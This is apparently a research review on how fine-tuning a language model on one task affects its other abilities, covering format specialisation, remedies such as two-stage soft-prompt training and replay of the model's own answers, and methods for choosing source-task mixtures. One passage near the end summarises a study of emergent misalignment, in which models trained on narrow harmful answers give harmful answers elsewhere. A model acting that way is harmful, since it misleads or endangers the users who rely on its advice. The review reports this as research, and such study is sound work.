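Classification training lowered Llama3-8B's generation scores by 61.0%, while generation training raised its classification scores by 10.6%. For OLMo-1B, averaged over versions saved during its pretraining, the changes were −61.4% and +0.3%. These figures average the percentage change on each dataset, so if ROUGE-L fell from 20 to 8 on one dataset (−60%) and from 10 to 9 on another (−10%), the result would be −35%.

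Sun and Dredze also used label probabilities for classification, and they point out that the untrained model performed at about the level of chance, so its score had little room to fall. The scoring method made a large difference in their comparison. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, an untrained model scored 0 when it had to write the label and 0.327 when they compared label probabilities. The evidence that models get worse at generation tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they don't get worse at classification.

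OLMo gained from fine-tuning mainly on datasets where its score had not already improved during pretraining. On datasets where it had improved, such as the commonsense dataset HellaSwag, fine-tuning the fully pretrained model changed scores by an average of −0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. On datasets where the score had never risen during pretraining, including MNLI and XSum, fine-tuning added an average of 0.290. The average gain on this second group was only 0.062 when fine-tuning started from a version with 1,000 pretraining steps. Further pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for these tasks that appeared in its scores only after fine-tuning.

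For HellaSwag and similar benchmarks, the models were instruction-tuned on a general collection rather than trained on the target task. The result therefore suggests that a model gains little from other tasks when it has already learned the target task in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much the target's own data would help. Training on other tasks can still make a model lose abilities it already had.

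### Did a high learning rate exaggerate the damage?

Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002, which is very high for fine-tuning all the weights of a large model. Sun and Dredze trained Llama3-8B at 0.000005, 400 times lower, and generation still got much worse. So the high rate probably made the problem worse, but it didn't create it.

The best evidence for this comes from *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. It includes Llama-2-7b, the model that Yang and colleagues used, trained at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table shows averages of the paper's published results for 16 pairs of tasks. The classification training here is sentiment analysis, and the generation tasks are translation and answering questions about a passage.

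| Model | Loss on generation after classification training | Loss on classification after generation training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (0.1 billion parameters) | 44% | 14% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 55% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7b | 12% | 4% |

Llama-2-7b lost 12% here but nearly everything in the earlier study. The datasets, prompts and scores also differ, so the learning rate may explain only part of the gap. Classification also does not seem generally safe, because Qwen2-0.5B lost almost as much in that direction as in the other.

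The earlier learning rate was less unusual than the factor of 400 suggests. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA, which works at higher rates, but they report that the average weight moved by at most 0.0001. With their optimiser, one early step at a rate of 0.002 would normally move each trained weight by about 0.002, so they probably trained only a small set of added weights.

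In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) confirm that training settings affect how much a model forgets. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools, reducing the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on a broad set of earlier abilities. They also repeated a published experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had forgotten a lot after training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With gentler settings, the model gained more on MMLU than in the original run and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Choosing the learning rate that scores best on the training task can therefore make a model needlessly worse at other tasks.

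A lower learning rate doesn't always do less damage to a model's other abilities, though. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that a short training run lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions. The score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5% at 0.00001. Perhaps the lower-rate run stopped when the model had learned little beyond the style of the training answers. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that low rates reduce forgetting but need substantially more steps, so a fair comparison has to give the lower-rate run those extra steps.

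### Do newer models behave the same way?

Small instruction-tuned models from 2025 still lose much of their ability to write useful answers when fine-tuned on short ones. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on 9,600 questions about technical documents or recent biomedical articles, with answers averaging about 30 tokens. SmolLM3's accuracy on IFEval fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training.

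Across the three models and two subjects, scores fell by an average of 35 points on instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code, all of which require written answers. On MMLU, where the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answer options, the average fell by only 0.4 points. Testing these models only on MMLU would therefore have missed the harm from fine-tuning, which is the same problem as in the 2024 studies.

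The models had learned to give short answers, and their median response on IFEval fell from 190 words to 20. When one prompt asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Across 60 fine-tuned models, those that shortened their answers most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on IFEval and 0.81 on mathematics.

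Pass rates fell by 11 points on instructions about length but by at least 55 points on instructions that required a particular structure or content, so short outputs can't be the whole problem. On the reasoning questions, the share of outputs from which the evaluators could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. The weak counterarguments in *ArgBench* may be a milder case of the same problem.

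Training on labels alone has even harsher effects. *CLSGen* (2026) tracked a model during classification-only training and found that its written explanations agreed less and less with its labels from the start. Eventually, many outputs became meaningless text, which is a more serious failure than answering in the wrong form. This is consistent with the poor writing of the customer-support specialists trained only on labels.

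In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by 33.2 points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% on mathematics but stopped following instructions about the format of its answers. Newer models are still vulnerable, although Joshi and colleagues' results show that large losses are avoidable in at least some cases. Shi and colleagues tested only models with around 4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may lose less.

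### Shared components inside the model

If two tasks rely on the same parts of a model, training on one could overwrite what the other needs. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* tested this on the four models in the table above with edge attribution patching, which treats a model as a network of components joined by edges. The components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

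For each input, they made a corrupted copy without the information that the task requires. In a film review that called the film "tedious", they masked that word. They then estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if one edge carried the signal from the corrupted copy:

importance of an edge = |average of (gradient · change in signal)|

The gradient measures how much the preference changes when the signal changes slightly. If the signal changes by 0.3 and each unit of change lowers the preference by 2, the edge scores 0.6. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and measured how much these sets overlapped.

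The formula is only an approximation, so it was checked by actually replacing the signals. Corrupting the top 400 edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, while corrupting 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. The selected edges matter more, but the random ones also matter a great deal, so the method doesn't neatly separate the parts of a model that serve a task from those that don't.

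Across the 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, more overlap between the tasks' important edges was associated with more damage in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small. But overlap alone doesn't lead to harm. In Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment analysis on film reviews and translation of everyday sentences shared 34% of their important edges, and training on the first lowered the score on the second by 99%. Two question-answering datasets shared 31%, yet training on one roughly tripled the score on the other. Pairs of datasets for the same task helped each other in 23 of 24 cases. The harm seems to depend on whether the new task requires the shared components to do something different.

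To test whether the components that two tasks share play a causal role, the researchers froze them and trained only the rest of the model on the first task. The score on the second task was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine reported cases, by 2% to 84%. They ran this test on only the two smaller recent models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B.

These gains are relative to a score that fine-tuning had already lowered, so they sound larger than they are. If a model has lost 90% of its score, an improvement of 84% takes it from 10% to about 18% of the original. The smallest gain from sentiment training, 8% for translation in Llama-3.2-1B, would take it from 10% to less than 11%.

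The paper also doesn't report a run that froze an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how far it can change, so freezing random components might have produced some of the recovery too. The experiment supports the idea that changes to shared components cause some of the loss, but it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from freezing those components in particular.

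Fine-tuning changed the models' internal representations most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, close to where a model turns them into words. This is compatible with format specialisation, since a learned tendency to write labels could well involve those layers, but the study didn't separate changes in format from changes in skill.

### Putting solved examples into the training prompts

One possible remedy is to include solved examples in every fine-tuning prompt, so that the model practises using the prompt to work out what to do. Yang and colleagues did this with one or two examples per prompt and 2,000 training inputs. It worked well for generation tasks. A model trained on XSum with one example per prompt did better on PeerRead, an unfamiliar summarisation dataset, than both the ordinary fine-tuned model and the original Llama-2. A model trained this way on question writing also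 outperformed its ordinary fine-tuned counterpart and Llama-2 on paraphrase detection and inference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples let the model rely on what it already knows, so training has to change it less. With the examples, the weights changed about 20% less on average for XSum and 7% less for question writing. That fits their explanation, though a smaller change doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting.

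Results were worse for classification training, where the examples generally lowered accuracy on the training task itself, possibly because they showed all the labels and encouraged the model to copy one. They did reduce the damage to Llama-2's performance on generation tasks. But when Wang and colleagues added one solved example to each RTE prompt for mT5, the model still scored about zero on trivia, translation and summarisation. If all the examples in training have the same format, a model can ignore them and still give a permitted answer.

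### Learning the format separately

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. In the first, they freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. They expect the soft prompt to absorb most of the format, since the format is learned first. It can also learn more than the format. On RTE, the soft prompt alone reached 91.3% accuracy, so it clearly learned much of the task too. In the second stage, they keep the soft prompt in place but frozen, and train the model. The soft prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", so the remaining training signal mostly concerns how to choose between them. For a task with a different format, they remove the soft prompt.

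The table shows mT5's scores on other tasks, with four solved examples in each prompt, after training on either RTE or English-to-French translation.

| Test task | Before training | RTE, ordinary | RTE, two-stage | French, ordinary | French, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB, inference (accuracy) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
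| English to German (BLEU) | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| XSum (ROUGE-2) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training on translation into French almost destroyed a model's performance at translating into German and Romanian, probably because the model had learned to answer in French. When a removable prompt held the format instead, training on the same data improved both, so format specialisation had been hiding positive transfer. An experiment that finds no benefit from a source task may therefore have missed transfer hidden in the same way, especially if the source and target tasks need different kinds of answer.

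The method did not reduce accuracy on RTE, which was 92.8% with two stages and 92.1% without. On French translation it scored 41.3, slightly below the 41.8 from ordinary training. The order of the stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, performance on trivia, translation and summarisation collapsed as before.

Even with ProMoT, translation into German remained below its starting score after RTE training, and summarisation got worse after French training. The starting scores were very low by current standards, so gains of this size are less likely in a model that already translates well.

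Training on RTE and French translation together was no substitute for training in two stages. With one solved example in the prompt, scores fell from 4.0 to 0.9 on English-to-German translation and from 6.4 to 0.4 on XSum after ordinary training on both tasks. The two-stage version scored 18.8 on German and 4.5 on XSum. A mixture of tasks with many kinds of output should do more to keep the model from defaulting to one kind, although the tasks can still interfere with one another.

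### Mixing in general instructions

Shi and colleagues kept the model in practice at ordinary requests. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions on mathematics, code, translation and other subjects. Each training step then combined 32 examples of the new material with 32 of these saved answers:

total loss = loss on the new answers + 0.25 × divergence from the original model

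The second term compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token in a saved answer. It's zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The penalty applies only to the texts in the saved set, so the choice of texts determines which behaviour it protects.

The researchers compared several choices. The table gives the average change in points from the original model, and the last column gives the gain on questions about the new material.

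| Added training data | IFEval | Maths | Reasoning | MMLU | Code | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −0.4 | −30.5 | +15.2 |
| Penalty on the new answers themselves | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | +0.1 | −21.4 | +14.0 |
| Text the model generates without a prompt | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −0.8 | −15.9 | +15.6 |
| Instructions with a dataset's answers | −7.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | −5.3 | −10.9 | +15.7 |
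| Instructions with the model's own answers | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | +15.5 |

Training the models on answers to general instructions as well prevented most of the damage to their other abilities without reducing what they learned. The models' own answers worked better than those supplied with the instructions, probably because the supplied answers have their own style, and learning it changes the models in another way.

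The special penalty added little. With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the average decline was 3.1 points when training on the model's own answers and 7.5 when training on the dataset's answers. With the penalty, it was 2.4. Anyone who can run the original model can therefore use this remedy by adding its answers to the training data.

The five benchmarks resemble the instructions in the saved set, so it's unclear how well the method protects abilities that the set leaves out, such as using very long documents. Marek and colleagues also found that self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models that pretraining had brought close to their capacity. Those models couldn't learn new information without overwriting some of the old.

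## Which other tasks help, and can this be predicted?

Training on a few well-chosen source tasks often works better than training on every available task, but a few tasks picked at random do much worse than the full set. Similarity to the target is an unreliable way to choose tasks, and trial runs that measure each source's effect work better. In a 2026 experiment, a mixture based on such runs scored 34% on an unseen task, compared with 22% for training on all the other tasks.

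### Eight tasks from the same papers

That experiment, in *A helps B while B hurts A*, used tasks that share one set of texts. The researchers took 110 scientific papers on the control of movement and had GPT-5-mini turn passages from them into questions and answers of eight types:

- filling in a blank
- multiple choice with one right answer
- multiple choice with several right answers
- matching terms to definitions
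- writing definitions
- explaining causes
- multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence
- critiques of a study's methods

The 88 oldest papers supplied the training data and the 22 newest supplied 14,618 test questions.

Every run used 6,000 training examples, split equally among its sources, so a run with six sources used 1,000 examples from each. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 94 mixtures and did the same with Mistral-24B, then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B on abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. Counting smaller models and follow-up tests, the study included 751 fine-tuning runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

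For each target, the analysis uses only runs that didn't train on it. That leaves 53 mixtures for each of the three hardest targets: causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques. The researchers fitted a simple additive model to the scores:

y(M) = μ + the sum of the effects of the sources in M

Here M is the set of source tasks, y(M) is the accuracy on the target, and μ is a constant. Each source has a single number for its effect on that target. If definitions and blanks together score 28% and blanks alone score 22%, the estimated effect of definitions from those two runs is +6 points. Least-squares regression uses all the runs to find the constant and the effects that minimize the squared differences between predicted and measured scores. To keep the effects separable, the researchers chose mixtures in which each source appears equally often at each mixture size.

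The total stays at 6,000 examples, so adding definitions to a mixture reduces the number of examples from every other source. The effect of a source in this model therefore includes any loss from having fewer examples of the others.

### Why more tasks can help on average and still be the wrong choice

Suppose that μ is 20 and three sources, A, B and C, have effects of +6, +2 and −5. The additive model then gives these invented scores:

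| Number of sources | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 26, B: 22, C: 15 | 21 |
| 2 | A and B: 28, A and C: 21, B and C: 17 | 22 |
| 3 | A, B and C: 23 | 23 |

The average rises by one point with each added task because the three effects average +1. Leaving out C gives a score of 28, but someone who saw only the last column would train on all three sources and score 23.

We can't tell from these scores whether variety itself adds a point per task. Effects of +5, +1 and −6, plus a bonus of one point for each task in the mixture, predict exactly the same results. For A and B together, 20 + 5 + 1 + 2 is again 28. The researchers prove that if each task may have its own effect, no set of runs can separate a bonus for the number of tasks from the average effect of a task. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The rise therefore shows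 that the average added task helped, but some of the added tasks may still have done harm.

The real scores follow the same pattern. On causal explanations, Qwen3-32B averaged 21.3% after training on one source and 36.4% after training on six. On definitions, the average fell from 32.0% to 29.0%.

The specific sources in a mixture predicted its score far better than the number of sources did. For mixtures left out of the fit, the table shows what share of the variation in scores within each target each kind of information explained.

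| Information used | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 11% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Which sources | 77% | 75% | 56% |
| Which sources, and which pairs of sources | 84% | 85% | 52% |

The last row shows that some combinations of sources do better or worse than the sum of the sources' individual effects, but one number per source captures most of what can be predicted.

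The best number of tasks can also depend on the amount of data. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compared 51 mixtures of programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and certain mixtures of three worked best with larger ones. Programming combined well with mathematics and badly with creative writing. The tests covered the same five tasks, so many of the mixtures contained the target task. The result is therefore more about mixing tasks in general than about replacing in-task data. It also doesn't show that variety itself becomes valuable, since the effect of an average added task may change with the amount of data.

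### Help in one direction and harm in the other

The estimated effects form a transfer map, with one entry for each pair of source and target. To make targets comparable, the researchers subtracted each target's average source effect from its entries. In the invented example, +6, +2 and −5 become +5, +1 and −6. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when that source replaces an average one. The table shows five pairs from the map for Qwen3-32B.

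| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | Critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |
| Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Training on definitions helps with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurts performance on definitions. Multi-hop questions are 1.24 points worse for definitions than an average source, and adding them to a mixture without increasing the budget lowers the definitions score by 1.92 points. On Qwen3-32B, the two directions clearly differ in 14 of the 28 task pairs, and in three of those, one direction clearly helps while the other clearly hurts. On Mistral-24B, the corresponding counts are 13 and four. On the cancer abstracts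 they are nine and zero, but that test set has only a tenth as many questions, so its estimates are much noisier.

Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *TaskWeb*, had already found such asymmetry between separate datasets. They trained small models on one of 22 language tasks, then on 1,000 examples of another, and compared the result with training on those 1,000 examples alone. Across about 25,000 such experiments, the effects in the two directions had the same sign in only 97 of 210 pairs, so it was almost impossible to predict whether task B would help task A from the fact that A helped B.

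Choosing source tasks by similarity has a basic problem, because a similarity score is the same in both directions even when transfer is not. If definitions are 80% similar to multi-hop questions, then multi-hop questions are 80% similar to definitions. Overlap between the model components that two tasks use has the same limitation.

It is unclear why critiques harm multi-hop questions so much. Answer length doesn't explain it, since critiques average 36.8 words and definitions, which help, average 32.2. Across the whole map, answer length is almost uncorrelated with the effects.

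### Choosing a mixture before training on it

The researchers used the map to choose training sources, keeping every source whose effect on the target was positive before the average was subtracted. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, this rule kept fill-in-the-blank questions, matching, definitions and causal explanations, and dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. They recorded the predicted gain over training on all seven sources, then trained the model on each mixture three times.

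| Target | Qwen3-32B, predicted / measured | Mistral-24B, predicted / measured | Cancer abstracts, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | +9.9 / +11.9 | +14.9 / +13.8 | +2.7 / +3.1 |
| Critiques | +3.5 / +8.0 | +5.0 / +8.6 | no change selected |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 / −0.9 | +3.8 / +2.5 | +1.2 / −1.0 |

The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 if we had predicted no difference between the mixtures. Both measured losses are small enough to be due to chance, and all six gains are clearly above zero.

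On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-32B scored 20% without fine-tuning, 22% after training on all seven sources and 34% after training on the selected four. On critiques, the corresponding scores were 7%, 8% and 16%. Training only on all seven sources would therefore have made other tasks look nearly useless for these two targets.

Most of the improvement came from removing critiques. A mixture of the other six sources, with 1,000 examples each, scored 32.1% on multi-hop questions. Adding critiques as a seventh source, which reduced the others to about 857 examples each, lowered the score to 22.0%.

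#### Similarity against measurement

For comparison, the researchers also chose the sources whose questions and answers most resembled the target's, using sentence embeddings (vectors meant to represent meaning). On multi-hop questions and critiques, these mixtures scored 3.1 to 9.7 points below the selected mixtures with the same number of sources. The five sources most similar to multi-hop questions included critiques, and a mixture of those five scored 12.9 points below the selected mixture on Qwen3-32B and 15.9 below on Mistral-24B.

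A simpler measurement did almost as well as the map. The researchers trained on each source alone, ranked the sources by the resulting target score, and mixed the best ones. This came within 2.7 points of the selected mixture on all six targets from the movement papers, and using only the single best source came within 2.4 points. Each comparison rests on one run per mixture, so differences this small mean little. The advantage over similarity therefore comes mainly from testing the sources, and the regression adds little. On the tasks other than the target, however, the selected mixtures scored an average of 2.7 points above the single best source, though 2.4 points below training on everything.

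#### How far the measurements carry over

The map was similar across models. The Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B maps had a correlation of 0.88 on the three hardest targets, and maps from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the Qwen3-32B map. When the researchers trained the smaller models on the mixtures selected on Qwen3-32B, 11 of 12 results were better than training on all seven sources, with an average gain of 4.4 points. It would be more practical to select mixtures on a small model and use them to train a large one. The similar maps suggest that this would work, but the recorded tests only applied mixtures from the large model to smaller ones.

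The map did not transfer well to the cancer abstracts, where its correlations with the two others were 0.55 and 0.28. In a retrospective check on those abstracts, choosing sources with a map fitted to them also did no better than using the widest mixture. The abstracts differ from the papers in more than subject matter, so it's hard to tell which difference is responsible. Someone with a new set of texts should probably run new trials. For the movement papers, 24 runs were enough to obtain 96% of the gain from the full set of trials on Qwen3-32B, and they took about 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

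#### What the scores leave open

The researchers counted an answer to an open question as correct if its embedding similarity to GPT-5-mini's reference answer exceeded 0.85, either for the whole answer or averaged over its sentences. No people judged the answers, so a source could help by teaching a model to phrase answers in the expected way. Training did change the format in some cases. Of Mistral-24B's answers on critiques, 94% had more than one sentence after training on all seven sources, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected six. When the researchers considered only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, were almost as large as before, but two of the smaller effects disappeared or reversed.

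Training order also mattered, at least for one pair of sources. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the same definitions and critiques scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last than when the critiques did. Some of the harm from critiques may therefore come from a learned behavior that later training can undo. The researchers had predicted similar effects for four other pairs, but none of those predictions was confirmed.

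The paper also reports no in-task score, so it is unknown how close the selected mixtures come to in-task training. The 34% on multi-hop questions might be most of what a model can learn from such papers or only a small part.

### Do a few chosen tasks beat a large collection?

Kim and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter T5. For each of eleven target tasks, they trained the model on different selections from their 22 tasks, then measured its accuracy on the target without fine-tuning it on that task.

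| Source tasks | Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the worst measured transfer | 10,000 | 46.3 |
| Five at random | 10,000 | 50.5 |
| Five most similar by text embedding | 10,000 | 56.6 |
| One similar task, picked by hand | 10,000 | 57.3 |
| All tasks except the target | 42,000 | 58.2 |
| Five most similar according to a GPT-3 model | 10,000 | 58.9 |
| Five chosen by TaskShop | 10,000 | 60.7 |
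| Five with the best measured transfer | 10,000 | 60.9 |

Training on five good sources worked better than training on the whole collection and used less than a quarter of the data, but training on five random sources scored almost eight points lower than the whole collection. Training on everything is therefore safer when nothing is known about which tasks help. The three selections based on similarity did about as well as training on everything.

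Choosing the best sources requires some knowledge of the target task. The measured transfer scores in the last row came from experiments that used 1,000 labelled target examples. TaskShop, which Kim and colleagues propose for new targets, needs at most 32. It estimates whether a source will help from that source's known effects on other tasks. For example, CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions, gets a high score if it has helped several tasks that resemble the target. This works because if task A helps B and B helps C, A usually helps C too. It did in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on how large the first two effects had to be.

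More than half of TaskShop's lead over the full collection comes from one target, a pronoun test called WSC, where it scored 59.4 against 44.4. On the other ten targets, the average lead is about 1.3 points. The 22 tasks include no long-form writing, so these results provide little evidence about generation.

Training on a single task can beat training on a large mixture. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate specialist model for each of the 296 prompts from the 36 datasets used to train T0. On eleven unseen classification datasets, a specialist trained only on CosmosQA averaged 54.6%, compared with 51.4% for the 3-billion-parameter T0.

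This finding surprised the researchers, but only seven of the 296 specialists beat T0, so it is a poor argument for training on one task without knowing which one to choose. They also picked the best specialist by its scores on the test datasets, so those scores somewhat overstate how well it would do on new datasets.

Jang and colleagues then tried to pick a specialist for each target by comparing the text of 32 unlabelled target inputs with the training inputs. The table also gives the result of picking each target's best specialist in hindsight.

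| Method | Eleven classification targets | Eight generation targets |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 51.4 | 38.0 |
| Specialist chosen by text similarity | 53.5 | 32.6 |
| Best specialist in hindsight | 63.4 | 51.7 |

Choosing a specialist by text similarity helped slightly on classification and hurt on generation. On one text simplification task, the chosen specialist scored 3.9, compared with 21.8 for T0 and 31.6 for the best specialist. The last row is an upper bound, since reaching it requires labelled test data, but the gap between the last two rows suggests that useful sources often existed and the similarity method did not select them.

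No specialist was best at every task. One trained to summarise dialogues beat T0 by 6.8 points on the generation targets but trailed it by 9.2 on classification.

### What similarity misses

Datasets on the same subject can teach a model different habits. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on nine datasets and tested each resulting model on all nine or close equivalents. They found that answer length and label balance often explained the results better than topic did.

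Answer length may affect which tasks help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that normally take several steps to solve, the original model scored 9.8%. Training on Goat, a dataset of arithmetic with short answers, raised this to 13.4%, and training on code raised it to 19.2%. Code may have helped more because the dataset's answers are closer in length to worked solutions, although it could also have taught the model to work in steps. Krishna and colleagues didn't test the same source with longer and shorter answers, which would have separated the two explanations. They did find that models trained on one generation task often answered another at a length between the original model's usual length and that of the new training data.

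**Label balance.** About 81% of the reviews in Flipkart, a sentiment dataset from an Indian online shop, are positive. Training on them raised accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 51.5% to 77.2%. When the researchers raised the share of negative training reviews to about half, accuracy on IMDB was only 57.8%, even though half of IMDB's reviews are negative too. The model classified too many film reviews as negative. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, so the model may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review.

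The opposite happened with detecting toxic text, where the model scored 50.1% after training on the more balanced data and 39.1% after training on the original data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that balanced data helps on tasks that need unbiased signals. But the toxicity dataset has two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%. The improvement may mean only that the model gave a permitted label more often.

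Unrelated training can also look helpful when most test examples share the same label. The original model scored 63.6% on Flipkart reviews. Training on toxicity detection raised this to 83.9%, while training on Amazon reviews, which are much more similar to Flipkart's, lowered it to 40.0%. If the test reviews have the same balance as the full dataset, a model that always answers "positive" would score about 81%, so toxicity training may have taught the model very little about sentiment. Amazon training may have lowered the score because Amazon reviews are labeled with one to five stars, while Flipkart's have three sentiment labels.

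Krishna and colleagues also measured similarity directly, in both meaning and writing style. The inference dataset MNLI was very similar to mathematics problems on both, but training on it left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 9.3%. Training on Flipkart reviews, which were very different in style from mathematics problems, raised the score to 14.6%. They think the reviews improved the model's handling of sentence structure. Their evidence is a correlation across problems, and the original model's tendency to stop too early could also explain part of the gain.

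Better predictive scores may still be possible without trial runs. In *DataProphet*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) studied 14 datasets for models that take both images and text, covering seven kinds of task. Intuitive similarity was again unreliable, and a source's effect depended more on the individual dataset than on its task category. Their score combines similarity with the diversity of the data and with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It ranked sources in nearly the same order as actual training did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.86, meaning about 93% of pairs were in the right order. Qi and colleagues report that data chosen this way gave results up to 6.9% better on average than uniform selection. Similarity can therefore be useful when combined with other measures. Nobody appears to have tested the same score on text-only tasks such as those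 above.

### Does the task have to match, or the domain?

When no source dataset matches the target exactly, developers may have to choose between the same task on other subjects and other tasks on the same subject. For example, a hospital that wants a model to sort incident reports could train it on sorted airline customer complaints or on summaries of medical notes.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared transfer across domains with transfer across tasks, though for unwanted behaviour instead of skill. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to give harmful answers elsewhere. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained models on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations,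 and tested them on all twelve.

The harmful behaviour spread more to the same task in other domains than to other tasks in the same domain. A model trained on harmful tutoring about medicine, for example, would tend to give harmful tutoring about finance too. The behaviour also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

Part of the difference may arise because a question about a risky investment leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to summarise a passage. To avoid this problem, Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of steps. Each task had two acceptable versions, such as giving the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained the model to use one version everywhere, then to switch to the other in a single cell. The switch spread widely across domains within the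 same task but much less to other tasks, even in similar domains.

This is only indirect evidence about skills, because the artificial model had met every task and domain in pretraining, so fine-tuning changed which version it preferred. Learning to mark the parts of an argument or write a good counterargument may require an ability the model doesn't yet have. The change also spread further to other tasks when the model had already learned the fine-tuning task well, although that comparison included only six tasks. So the grid is probably better evidence about cases where fine-tuning brings out an existing ability than about cases where it teaches a new one.

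The evidence on skills is mixed. In the hate speech experiments, transfer was much better when an equivalent task remained in the training data. But a Llama-2 model trained to summarise one news collection got worse at summarising another, so matching the task isn't always enough.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy more broadly in *Donors and Recipients*, varying languages instead of domains. They trained nine models, each time on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of eleven languages, then tested them on every combination of benchmark and language. Training on the same task in another language raised accuracy by an average of 1.25 points, about 62% of the gain from training on the same task and language. Training on another task raised it by 0.81 points in the same language and 0.78 points in a different one.

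The averages favour matching the task, but the individual benchmarks don't agree:

| Target | Same task, other languages | Other tasks, same language |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +3.91 | −0.10 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | +0.69 | +2.78 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | −0.03 | +0.52 |

The advantage of matching the task comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA. Without it, the averages would be 0.36 points for training on the same task and 1.11 for training on other tasks. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which the models learned to produce the full text of the question and answer, rather than only the letter of the right option. The researchers note that this difference may have affected the results.

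When the task changed and the language stayed the same, the choice of source explained only 2% of the variation, while the choice of target explained 49%. This is compatible with the large differences between sources in the transfer map, because the map compares sources separately for each target, whereas the 2% measures whether some sources are better for all targets. Another 41% of the variation was unexplained, which includes noise and effects specific to one pairing of source and target. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that the targets that gained most from a given source differed widely across the nine models, so results from one model are a weak guide to the best pairing for another.

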